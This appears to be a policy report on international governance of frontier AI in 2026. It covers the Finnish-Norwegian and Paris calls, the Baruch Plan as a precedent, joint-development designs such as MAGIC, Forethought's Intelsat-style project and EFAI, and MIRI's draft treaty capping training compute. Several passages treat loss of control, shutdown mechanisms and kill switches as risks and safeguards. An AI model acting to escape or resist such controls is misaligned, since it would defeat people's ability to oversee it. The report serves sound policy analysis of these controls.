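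The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, could agree on standards for American companies, but China isn't a member. The G20 includes both countries and is small enough for leaders to negotiate in one room, but it has no inspectors and relies on consensus. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates national financial regulators without having legal power over them. A similar board for AI would be easier to create than an inspectorate, but it could also be ignored more easily.

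#### Who signed and who stayed out

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Two of them, the president and the prime minister, represented Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the call began with 20 countries and the Commission. Some reports mistakenly gave the number of leaders, 22, as the number of countries. Eleven of the countries were European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

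Another country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Global Issues reported that the total had reached 32 states and the Commission by 20 November.

The United States and China did not sign. Stubb argued that guardrails were in both countries' interest and hoped that growing support would lead more countries to join. On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

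France, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom also had not signed at the launch. Neither had India, Japan or South Korea, as Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* notes. So Canada and Germany were the only G7 members to sign at first, which makes the G7 a less promising home for the institution than Støre suggested.

### The Paris Call

France was already working on an initiative of its own. In June 2026 the US government had ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless the Commerce Department granted a licence. Washington cited national security, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The models are good at finding security flaws in software, so governments and companies abroad wanted them for their own defence.

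President Macron raised the matter at that month's G7 summit in Évian. He welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". The leaders discussed letting vetted "trusted partners" use the models, and Macron announced that several democracies would build a platform for common standards, as cash.ch's *G7-Gipfel* reports.

On 9 November he brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the Paris summit's statement of February 2025. Like the Finnish-Norwegian call, it concerns oversight. Its signatories made commitments in three areas.

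The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits governments, developers and researchers to establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will concentrate on loss of control and on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will also publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository.

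**Incident alerts.** The signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. They will study whether to create an international mechanism for this. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper.

**Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, give qualified independent evaluators access, and build in ways to shut a model down. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

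The shutdown commitment works only for models that run on a developer's own servers or those of a cooperating cloud company, so it doesn't work for models with public weights, such as some of Mistral's.

The French presidency described the Call as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That is generous, since companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul, which the Call cites. The Call does go further than the Seoul commitments on incident alerts and liability.

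Critics focused on enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that it contained no shared risk limits. A developer could therefore test a model, publish alarming results and release it anyway. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he agreed with everything in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

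The text does promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, how much this requires depends largely on the US government, which is their main authority and has not signed. The commitment to publish test results is more useful than the critics acknowledge, because outsiders can see whether a company has kept it.

#### Attending and signing

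Six states signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, so the new text initially brought in only one more government. Its main achievement was to add companies. Ten signed:

- Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which are based in the United States
- Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, from Europe
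- Cohere, from Canada
- Sakana AI, from Japan

Four research and civil-society groups signed, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation led by Yoshua Bengio. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

Several governments took part without signing that day. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and repeated his government's promise to take AI to the G20. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but stressed that states might take different approaches to monitoring models. Global News counted Japan among the first endorsers, but the official list does not include it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended. Attending let all three influence the discussion without accepting any of the commitments. Macron nevertheless wrote afterwards, in a post translated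 by NDTV (2026), that he had secured commitments "from everyone".

By 20 November, 17 states had signed the Call, but still only ten developers had. Governments seem to have been easier to recruit than the remaining companies, perhaps because most governments have no frontier model to test or shut down.

### What leverage middle powers have

Macron's idea of making the Call's principles a condition of market access would force Google and Meta to accept them or lose customers. France could apply such a rule to its own public contracts, but extending it to the whole European market would need agreement within the European Union. The rule would also need much more precise wording, since a customs officer or a court can't apply a general principle of accountability.

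Some European governments have begun to use their power as large customers. In June France announced an initiative to steer large European buyers, including companies, ministries and public agencies, towards European suppliers. It also decided to replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French competitor, ChapsVision, as Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats* reports. France made these choices to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, but it could use the same purchasing power to demand safety tests.

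Market access gives buyers less leverage, however, when the seller's government controls the supply. In June, Europeans wanted Anthropic's best models and the US government blocked their access, so a European threat to exclude those models would have had little effect at the time. Excluding a model also hurts the buyer, particularly if hospitals and banks need it to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

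The Netherlands, one of the signatories, has a more unusual kind of leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. In principle, the Dutch government could make exports of these machines depend on safety commitments. But ASML relies on American components, which the United States could withhold in retaliation, and a long interruption would also hurt Dutch industry. The threat would be more credible if Japan joined in, since it also makes essential chip-making equipment, but Japan had signed neither text at its launch.

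Middle powers also have researchers and energy. Canada has put $150 million into Bengio's attempt to build safer AI. In a Paris Peace Forum publication (2025), Bengio and research groups from Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Canada proposed that states pool computing infrastructure, data and talent to develop advanced AI together. This joint project would go further than either call. But researchers can move, and American companies can usually pay them more. Norway and Canada have plentiful hydroelectric power for data centres, but developers can look for electricity elsewhere, and local people may not want data centres nearby. After public opposition, Canada's government has already negotiated a voluntary agreement with AI companies on noise, pollution and water use.

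Most of these countries lack a frontier AI developer and enough computing power to create one. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, adds that many countries can't test models from abroad. A government that can't test a model must rely on the developer or another country to tell it whether the model meets its conditions for market access. A shared testing service would help these countries sooner than a shared laboratory, and would cost far less.

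### Signatories with programmes of their own

Several signatories are also funding AI at home. Canada, which signed both calls, announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere in the autumn of 2026, more than ten times what it has given Bengio's project. Carney said Canadians were "not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else" by people they didn't know or trust. Cohere has also signed the Paris Call, and the Canadian government now has a financial interest in a company whose safety it has promised to oversee.

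France has pursued what European officials call digital sovereignty, the ability to run essential services without depending on foreign technology. At the summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, though RUSI describes this as private money. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for digital affairs, said in June 2026 that France was fighting for its independence and "also our survival". She did not want Europe to repeat its late start in cloud computing, where it now depends heavily on American companies.

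Germany, which signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, gives similar reasons. Its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants to strengthen German independence and develop domestic products. Germany and France plan to use software from Mistral and the German company SAP in public administration. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, expects the partnership to bring in several hundred million euros, according to French Tech Journal.

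These programmes are compatible with both calls, since neither includes a demand that states stop building AI. A government with a capable developer at home may also find it easier to test foreign models and recruit people who understand them. But Canada, France and Germany are supporting national companies because they don't want to depend on a technology that another country controls, which is much the same reason Washington gives for protecting its own companies. The American order in June gave them good reason to fear this, and made them less likely to fund a common laboratory unless they could be sure that no partner would cut off their access.

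## An international body that builds the technology: from the Baruch Plan to "CERN for AI"

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed that an international body should own the technology. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI because it was a rare case in which influential people in the leading country seriously considered giving up a monopoly. No government has offered as much for AI. But several groups of researchers have designed bodies that would build the most advanced systems on behalf of many states, and in December 2026 seven European countries launched a small joint laboratory.

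### The plan of 1946

The UN created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to work out what the United States should propose there. The consultants finished their design, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March.

The consultants assumed that inspection alone would not work. A country that mined its own uranium and ran its own reactors could switch from electricity to bombs, and inspectors might notice too late. They therefore wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's fissionable raw materials and run every mine, refinery and factory that produced them. The Authority would also have its own reactors and laboratories, and would study military as well as peaceful uses. States would close all their facilities that had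 a military use. They could still run power stations, using "denatured" fuel from the Authority that the consultants wrongly believed no one could turn into a bomb.

This would have been a fully joint project, because the Authority would have developed the technology as well as policing it. Its plants would have been spread across many countries in what the consultants called a "strategic balance", so no country would get them all if the agency broke up and each government seized the plants on its own soil. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on transparency and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union rather than immediate punishment.

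Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, made the plan harsher. He presented it on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). In his version, private companies could do the mining and refining, and the Authority would own or manage only activities "potentially dangerous to world security". Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not block a penalty against itself.

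Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in later stages, and would keep making bombs until the Authority existed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto. Moscow would have revealed its secrets at the start, while Washington could have abandoned the process halfway through and lost little by it. Six months earlier, the State Department had offered the Soviets a looser sequence, in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

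Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order of the steps. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone checked whether the Soviet Union was building some. Historians believe Moscow never expected Washington to accept.

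Baruch focused on opposing the veto, which probably mattered less than he claimed. If a great power had been caught making bombs in secret, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, and no voting rule could have made that threat much more credible.

In December 1946, ten members voted for the American plan and none against, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstentions were understood as a veto. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and neither had slowed its atomic programme. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

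### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. But they warn against judging every such plan by the outcome of one case, which a single large shock might have changed. They pay more attention to how the people involved made their decisions than to the outcome.

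The study found that governments can adopt radical proposals surprisingly quickly. A passage from it in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* says that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics both help. The study also found that such a plan may need support from people who care mainly about national power. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, came to support international control when he realised that the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate with the Soviets. An AI project might win over similar officials for similar reasons, though they could drop it just as quickly.

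The United States and China would have almost the same dispute over the order of steps. Washington would take the risk if American companies handed over their model weights before inspectors had seen China's data centres, and Beijing would take it if China opened its data centres first. They would also have less time to reach agreement, because China's best AI models are only six to nine months behind American ones. In September 1944, two leading American science officials warned that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years, which turned out to be about right.

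The analogy fails in several other ways, most of which make joint control of AI harder:

- States owned nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies build AI and sell it all over the world. A government that wanted to give AI to an international body would first have to take it from its owners.
- Bombs lose value at the margin. Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more warheads add little. No comparable plateau is visible for AI, so there is no obvious point at which a leader could afford to stop.
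- Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, and uranium is easier to track than software.
- The world had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has had nothing comparable, and the risk of an accident is much harder to picture.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences that favour cooperation now. They thought today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and had more compatible economic systems. They wrote in March 2021, before the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and their point about trust looks weaker now.

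Governments eventually accepted a much more modest system for nuclear energy. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and in 1957 states set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept its inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals. In the terms used here, this is a system of verified limits on the countries that are behind. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post about AI, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Only a few countries have built bombs since 1957, which mostly supports this conclusion, but Oppenheimer's group was right that inspection has limits. North Korea accepted inspectors, then left the treaty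 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Three designs for AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the proposal closest to the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban large training runs everywhere else. Like Oppenheimer's group, they think checking other people's work is not enough, because a model might gain dangerous abilities during training and someone has to be able to stop the training itself.

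MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and try to rebuild them in a form that people can understand and control. They would move on to more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as those for medical research, which cost almost nothing to share. *Taking control* (2023), a second paper proposing MAGIC, proposes allowing innovation only after world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe.

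Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address whether such a ban is politically feasible. They offer as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and there is not yet a substitute for a frontier model. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, draws a less hopeful lesson from the Baruch Plan, which is that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest. Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, runs ControlAI.

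The second design follows a commercial model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, are poor models because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Members invested in it and shared the returns.

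Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The author calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Unlike MAGIC, it would aim to reach superintelligence.

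"CERN for AI" is the least precise of the three names. CERN, the physics laboratory that European states have shared since 1954, does basic research and publishes the results, so its members did not need to stop a military rival from building a similar machine. When the United States later began a larger accelerator, no one saw it as a threat. Politicians and researchers have used the label for several different things, including a centre for AI in science that the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed in March 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large-scale initiative on artificial intelligence*.

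The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has worked out the most ambitious version. Its *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years and recommends a "joint undertaking", a legal form that lets the EU run a body together with member countries and companies. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* adds that the laboratory would probably need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The laboratory is meant to give Europe trustworthy AI of its own and wouldn't control AI built by others.

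| | MAGIC | Intelsat-style project | "CERN for AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs, ideally with the US and China among the first; fewer would take part in the research | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others may buy in | The EU and its member states, perhaps with partners such as Canada, Switzerland and the UK |
| Funding | Member states; no budget given | Countries and companies buy shares | The EU, member states and companies; later also licences and rented computing time |
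| Votes | No rule given | By shareholding, with 52 per cent for the US; companies can't vote | Not settled; the think tank advises against requiring consensus |
| Security of the weights | An isolated, guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights | Strong cybersecurity at a handful of sites |
| Benefits | All signatories, shared equitably | Shareholders; a tenth of the shares go to countries that don't train frontier models | Mainly European industry, science and public services |
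| Rival projects | Illegal everywhere | Members give them up; other countries that persist lose access to AI trade | Legal |

Forethought's voting rules would give the United States more control than its 52 per cent of the votes suggests. The United States could make everyday decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the models or whether to release weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent of the votes, so all nine would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision. The United States alone, or any four founders, could block one.

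The smaller founders' main protection would be control over hardware. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, so if one government tried to seize the project, its partners could shut it down. This arrangement resembles the strategic balance of 1946.

The designs differ most on China's role. The MAGIC paper expresses hope that the United States and China will champion the consortium together. Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, so its design would invite China to join later. To make China more likely to join, it also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The United States and China would each still have to stop training frontier models at home, and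 neither has shown any sign of wanting to.

### What Europe has funded

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*. Most of the money has gone to computing centres instead. In February 2025 she announced €20 billion for four of them, with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* describes the model as CERN-like.

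These centres became the "AI gigafactories". On 30 July 2026 the Commission called for bids to build seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026). France immediately promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from any gigafactory built in France, Agence Europe reports. The gigafactories will join 19 smaller "AI factories" built around public supercomputers. The EU and participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to these smaller factories and their satellite sites, according to EU Reporter.

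The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* calls the new centres "private-led". Companies and researchers will use them to train their own models, so the centres are shared infrastructure rather than a joint project. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two AI professors, object that this isn't what CERN's founders did. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they call for one research centre with long-term public funding and its own staff, and warn against repackaging the idea of a "CERN for AI". They have a point about the label, since a building full of rented chips has no research programme. But a research centre without chips couldn't train a frontier model either, and Europe needed to start with either the chips or the research centre.

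Other programmes support single teams. The European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which opened in February 2026, will fund one project to train a frontier model, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The model must have at least 400 billion parameters, and the winner will train it on Europe's public supercomputers.

Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a €125 million competition open to teams from all over Europe. Cyber Valley's *Call for applications* says ten teams will initially receive €3 million each. According to the OECD, SPRIND planned to start funding them in July 2026, and in autumn 2028 it will choose up to three laboratories that will then try to raise €1 billion each. The competition is meant to found new companies, and other governments have no share in the results.

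In October 2026, CERN itself agreed with Mistral to build Flare, a model that will be trained on simulated particle collisions and help physicists identify particles. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that the partners disclosed neither a budget nor a timetable.

#### The European Future AI Initiative

The closest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the founders will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Italy and Poland had not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for oversight when it opened in September, so joint research seems to have attracted some governments that joint oversight did not.

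According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states participating in the EFAI laboratory are preparing a consortium to hold their computing capacity. The consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. Other states can join.

The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at over €1 billion, not all of it in cash. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include Schwarz Digits, a German technology firm, and AMD, an American chip maker, although the project is meant to reduce dependence on the United States. The seven governments are still studying whether to provide 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year.

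That much time would keep about 11,400 processors running continuously. The Centre for Future Generations wanted 200,000 superchips, which contain 400,000 processors, about 35 times as many. The money is also roughly a thirtieth of the think tank's estimate, and EFAI's private partners will spread their contribution over five years rather than three.

EFAI's founders seem to know that they can't compete on scale. They want the laboratory to study new training methods, tools for scientists, and models of the physical world that predict how a scene will change after an action. Such research is too expensive for a university group and too far from a product for most investors. The research might produce the next important idea in AI, but it won't give the seven governments a substitute for Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models in the next few years.

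EFAI is also late. France, Germany and the Commission announced a "European Frontier AI Initiative" in November 2025 and planned to launch it in late March 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). In February they still had not settled its funding, location or leadership (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). Work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after the announcement, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

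### A shared project for middle powers

All of EFAI's founders belong to the EU, but some researchers want a wider group of middle powers to build advanced AI together, without waiting for the United States or China. Yoshua Bengio and research groups from five countries published a proposal for this through the Paris Peace Forum in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* also suggested that Canadian, Swiss and British partners join the European laboratory and contribute researchers, money and infrastructure.

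The main argument for such a project is that countries could lose access to foreign models, and the US order of June 2026 made this argument much more persuasive. ABP Live's *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse* presents the order as a reason for new Franco-German efforts, including a joint centre between the two countries' public AI research institutes. Countries could also afford more together than any of them could alone. The think tank estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, which would soon put it beyond most national budgets.

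A Forethought author discusses the same idea under the name "Airbus for AGI", mainly as a bargaining tool. Allied democracies could threaten to build their own AGI if the United States refused to share control of its project. They could also buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. This might work if Washington believed them. However, European governments founded Airbus in 1970, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. A group that started an AI programme now would need years to build data centres, and during that time it would depend on American chips, whose sale Washington could block. The threat would be more believable if the countries had already pooled a large amount of computing power, but EFAI's 100 million hours are too few.

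A middle-power laboratory would have more immediate uses that don't require it to catch up with the leaders. It could keep a reasonably good model running if a supplier withdrew, and do safety research that companies neglect.

### Objections and replies

#### Concentration of power

A body with a monopoly on AGI could become more powerful than any government, and whoever captured it would gain that power. The Forethought paper accepts this as a drawback compared with well-regulated private companies. But it argues that a purely American project is the more likely alternative, and that a coalition is less likely to turn into a dictatorship because each member will fear the others and insist on checks.

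That reply is reasonable for members, who would have votes and kill switches. The rest of the world would have cheap but restricted access, a few shares, and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The author admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. MAGIC would be fairer in principle, but the proposal does not explain who would give the orders.

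#### Theft of the weights

The more countries take part, the more people could leak or steal a model. When *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable.

Supporters answer that governments can protect secrets better than companies do. Five of the founding members Forethought proposes already share intelligence with one another. MAGIC's staff would undergo strict background checks, work in separate compartments and face prison for disclosing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which the US military hid from the public between 1942 and 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the project is a poor example, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed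 details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, the most important rival.

Splitting encrypted weights among the founders would make a stored copy harder to steal. But servers have to decrypt a model to run it, so an attacker inside a working data centre might still steal the whole model. Forethought's proposal includes the method only "if technically feasible".

#### Slower progress

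International bodies are often slow. EFAI, for example, missed its launch date. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. They regard slow progress on capabilities as an advantage, provided that the ban on rivals holds, but if it fails, a cautious project falls behind.

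Forethought proposes that the project go faster at first, using much larger training runs to build a lead that would let it pause for a few months at the most dangerous point. The author would accept reaching AGI sooner in exchange for more control over the final stage of development. This is a gamble because the acceleration would be certain, while the pause would depend on the members agreeing to it later, when the commercial and military temptation to continue would be strongest.

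#### One more racer

A shared laboratory would add another competitor unless it replaced the existing ones. MAGIC and the Intelsat-style project are meant to avoid this by ending frontier training elsewhere, which would work only if the key countries joined or complied. "CERN for AI" is not designed to end other frontier training. The Centre for Future Generations replies that a public non-profit body can do careful research without the pressure on private laboratories to "release or perish".

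European leaders have not always described their plans in that spirit. Income Magazine's *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris în proiecte* reports that, on the day EFAI was launched in Paris, President Macron said Europe could win "this race" against the United States and China. He was speaking after a meeting with eight European companies, at which Mistral and ASML agreed to develop computing capacity for frontier models. For now the objection hardly applies to EFAI, which is too small to make the United States or China speed up. It would matter much more for a laboratory as large as the think tank wants.

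#### Why a leader would share

This is the hardest objection to answer, because the United States already leads in compute and models, and its partners have to offer something it lacks.

The Forethought paper lists several inducements. Partners could share the cost of training runs, which it projects will reach $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. They could supply researchers who might refuse to help one country dominate the world, and could guarantee the project first claim on advanced chips and chip-making machines. They could also threaten to withhold those machines, sell them to China or close their markets to American AI. At the extreme, a frightened government might threaten to attack data centres.

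He concedes that many of these threats are far outside what governments would consider today. He thinks they would become more plausible if leaders expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, because countries outside the project would then fear losing all their power. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. In that case the main attraction of a joint project would be sharing its costs, and a government whose companies can raise the money themselves has little reason to accept foreign kill switches.

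That helps to explain why his terms are so generous to the United States. Baruch also tried to protect the American position in 1946, by putting disarmament last, and the Soviet Union would not accept his plan. Allies might accept Forethought's version more easily, since they have no frontier programmes comparable to the American one to give up. China does have such a programme, and Forethought offers it less than Baruch offered the Soviet Union, which would at least have had a seat from the beginning.

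## Agreements to limit or slow development, and how they would be checked

Another proposal would give China the same standing as the United States from the first day, in an agreement that stops both countries from building superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafted the text and a commentary on each article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI thinks the most likely outcome is catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

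Under the draft treaty, members would accept verified limits on AI development but would not build AI together. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the limits, perhaps decades from now, once there is a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. Earlier attempts include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also contained a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

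### What states would limit

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can reliably predict before training whether a model will be that capable, so the draft limits training compute as a proxy. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be treated as trying to build superintelligence, so the other members would not have to prove intent.

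Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The cap on further training of models that existed before the agreement would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't stop people from running them but could stop large improvements.

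Developers already exceed the cap. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments may give the European Future AI Initiative 100 million processor-hours a year, which on H100s would be enough for about 350 runs at the cap. The agreement would therefore restrict this modest European laboratory as well as the leading companies.

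Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low cap because they think one set too high could be disastrous, and because they expect better methods to let developers do more with the same compute. They point out that countries have accepted limits below their existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

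Members would also have to register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger, monitored data centre and use them remotely.

### The cap in days of computing

The figure of 16 chips is consistent with the limits on training. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format and roughly twice as many in a less precise 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer would train in the 8-bit format at half the chip's top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip would therefore do about 989 trillion (9.89 × 10¹⁴) useful operations a second, and 16 chips would do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶.

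10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 731 days

An unregistered cluster of the largest permitted size would therefore need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the cap. Larger clusters are much faster but harder to hide. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily states could find them.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding it |
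|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Probably quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips looks like the hardest case. It would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford, and it could exceed the cap in under two weeks. But with 2025 methods, a training run at the cap would produce nothing better than models that already exist. To use a hundred times as much compute, the same cluster would have to run undetected for more than three years.

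### How members would check one another

Verification would start with finding the chips. Governments would require owners to report their clusters, then compare the reports with sales records and electricity use. They could also interview technicians who build data centres and have the police pursue smugglers. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are.

Each country would give a new technical body a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. The common deadline would ease the kind of dispute over who goes first that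 helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is easier because the industry is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only ASML produces, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. China's own chip industry is a partial exception.

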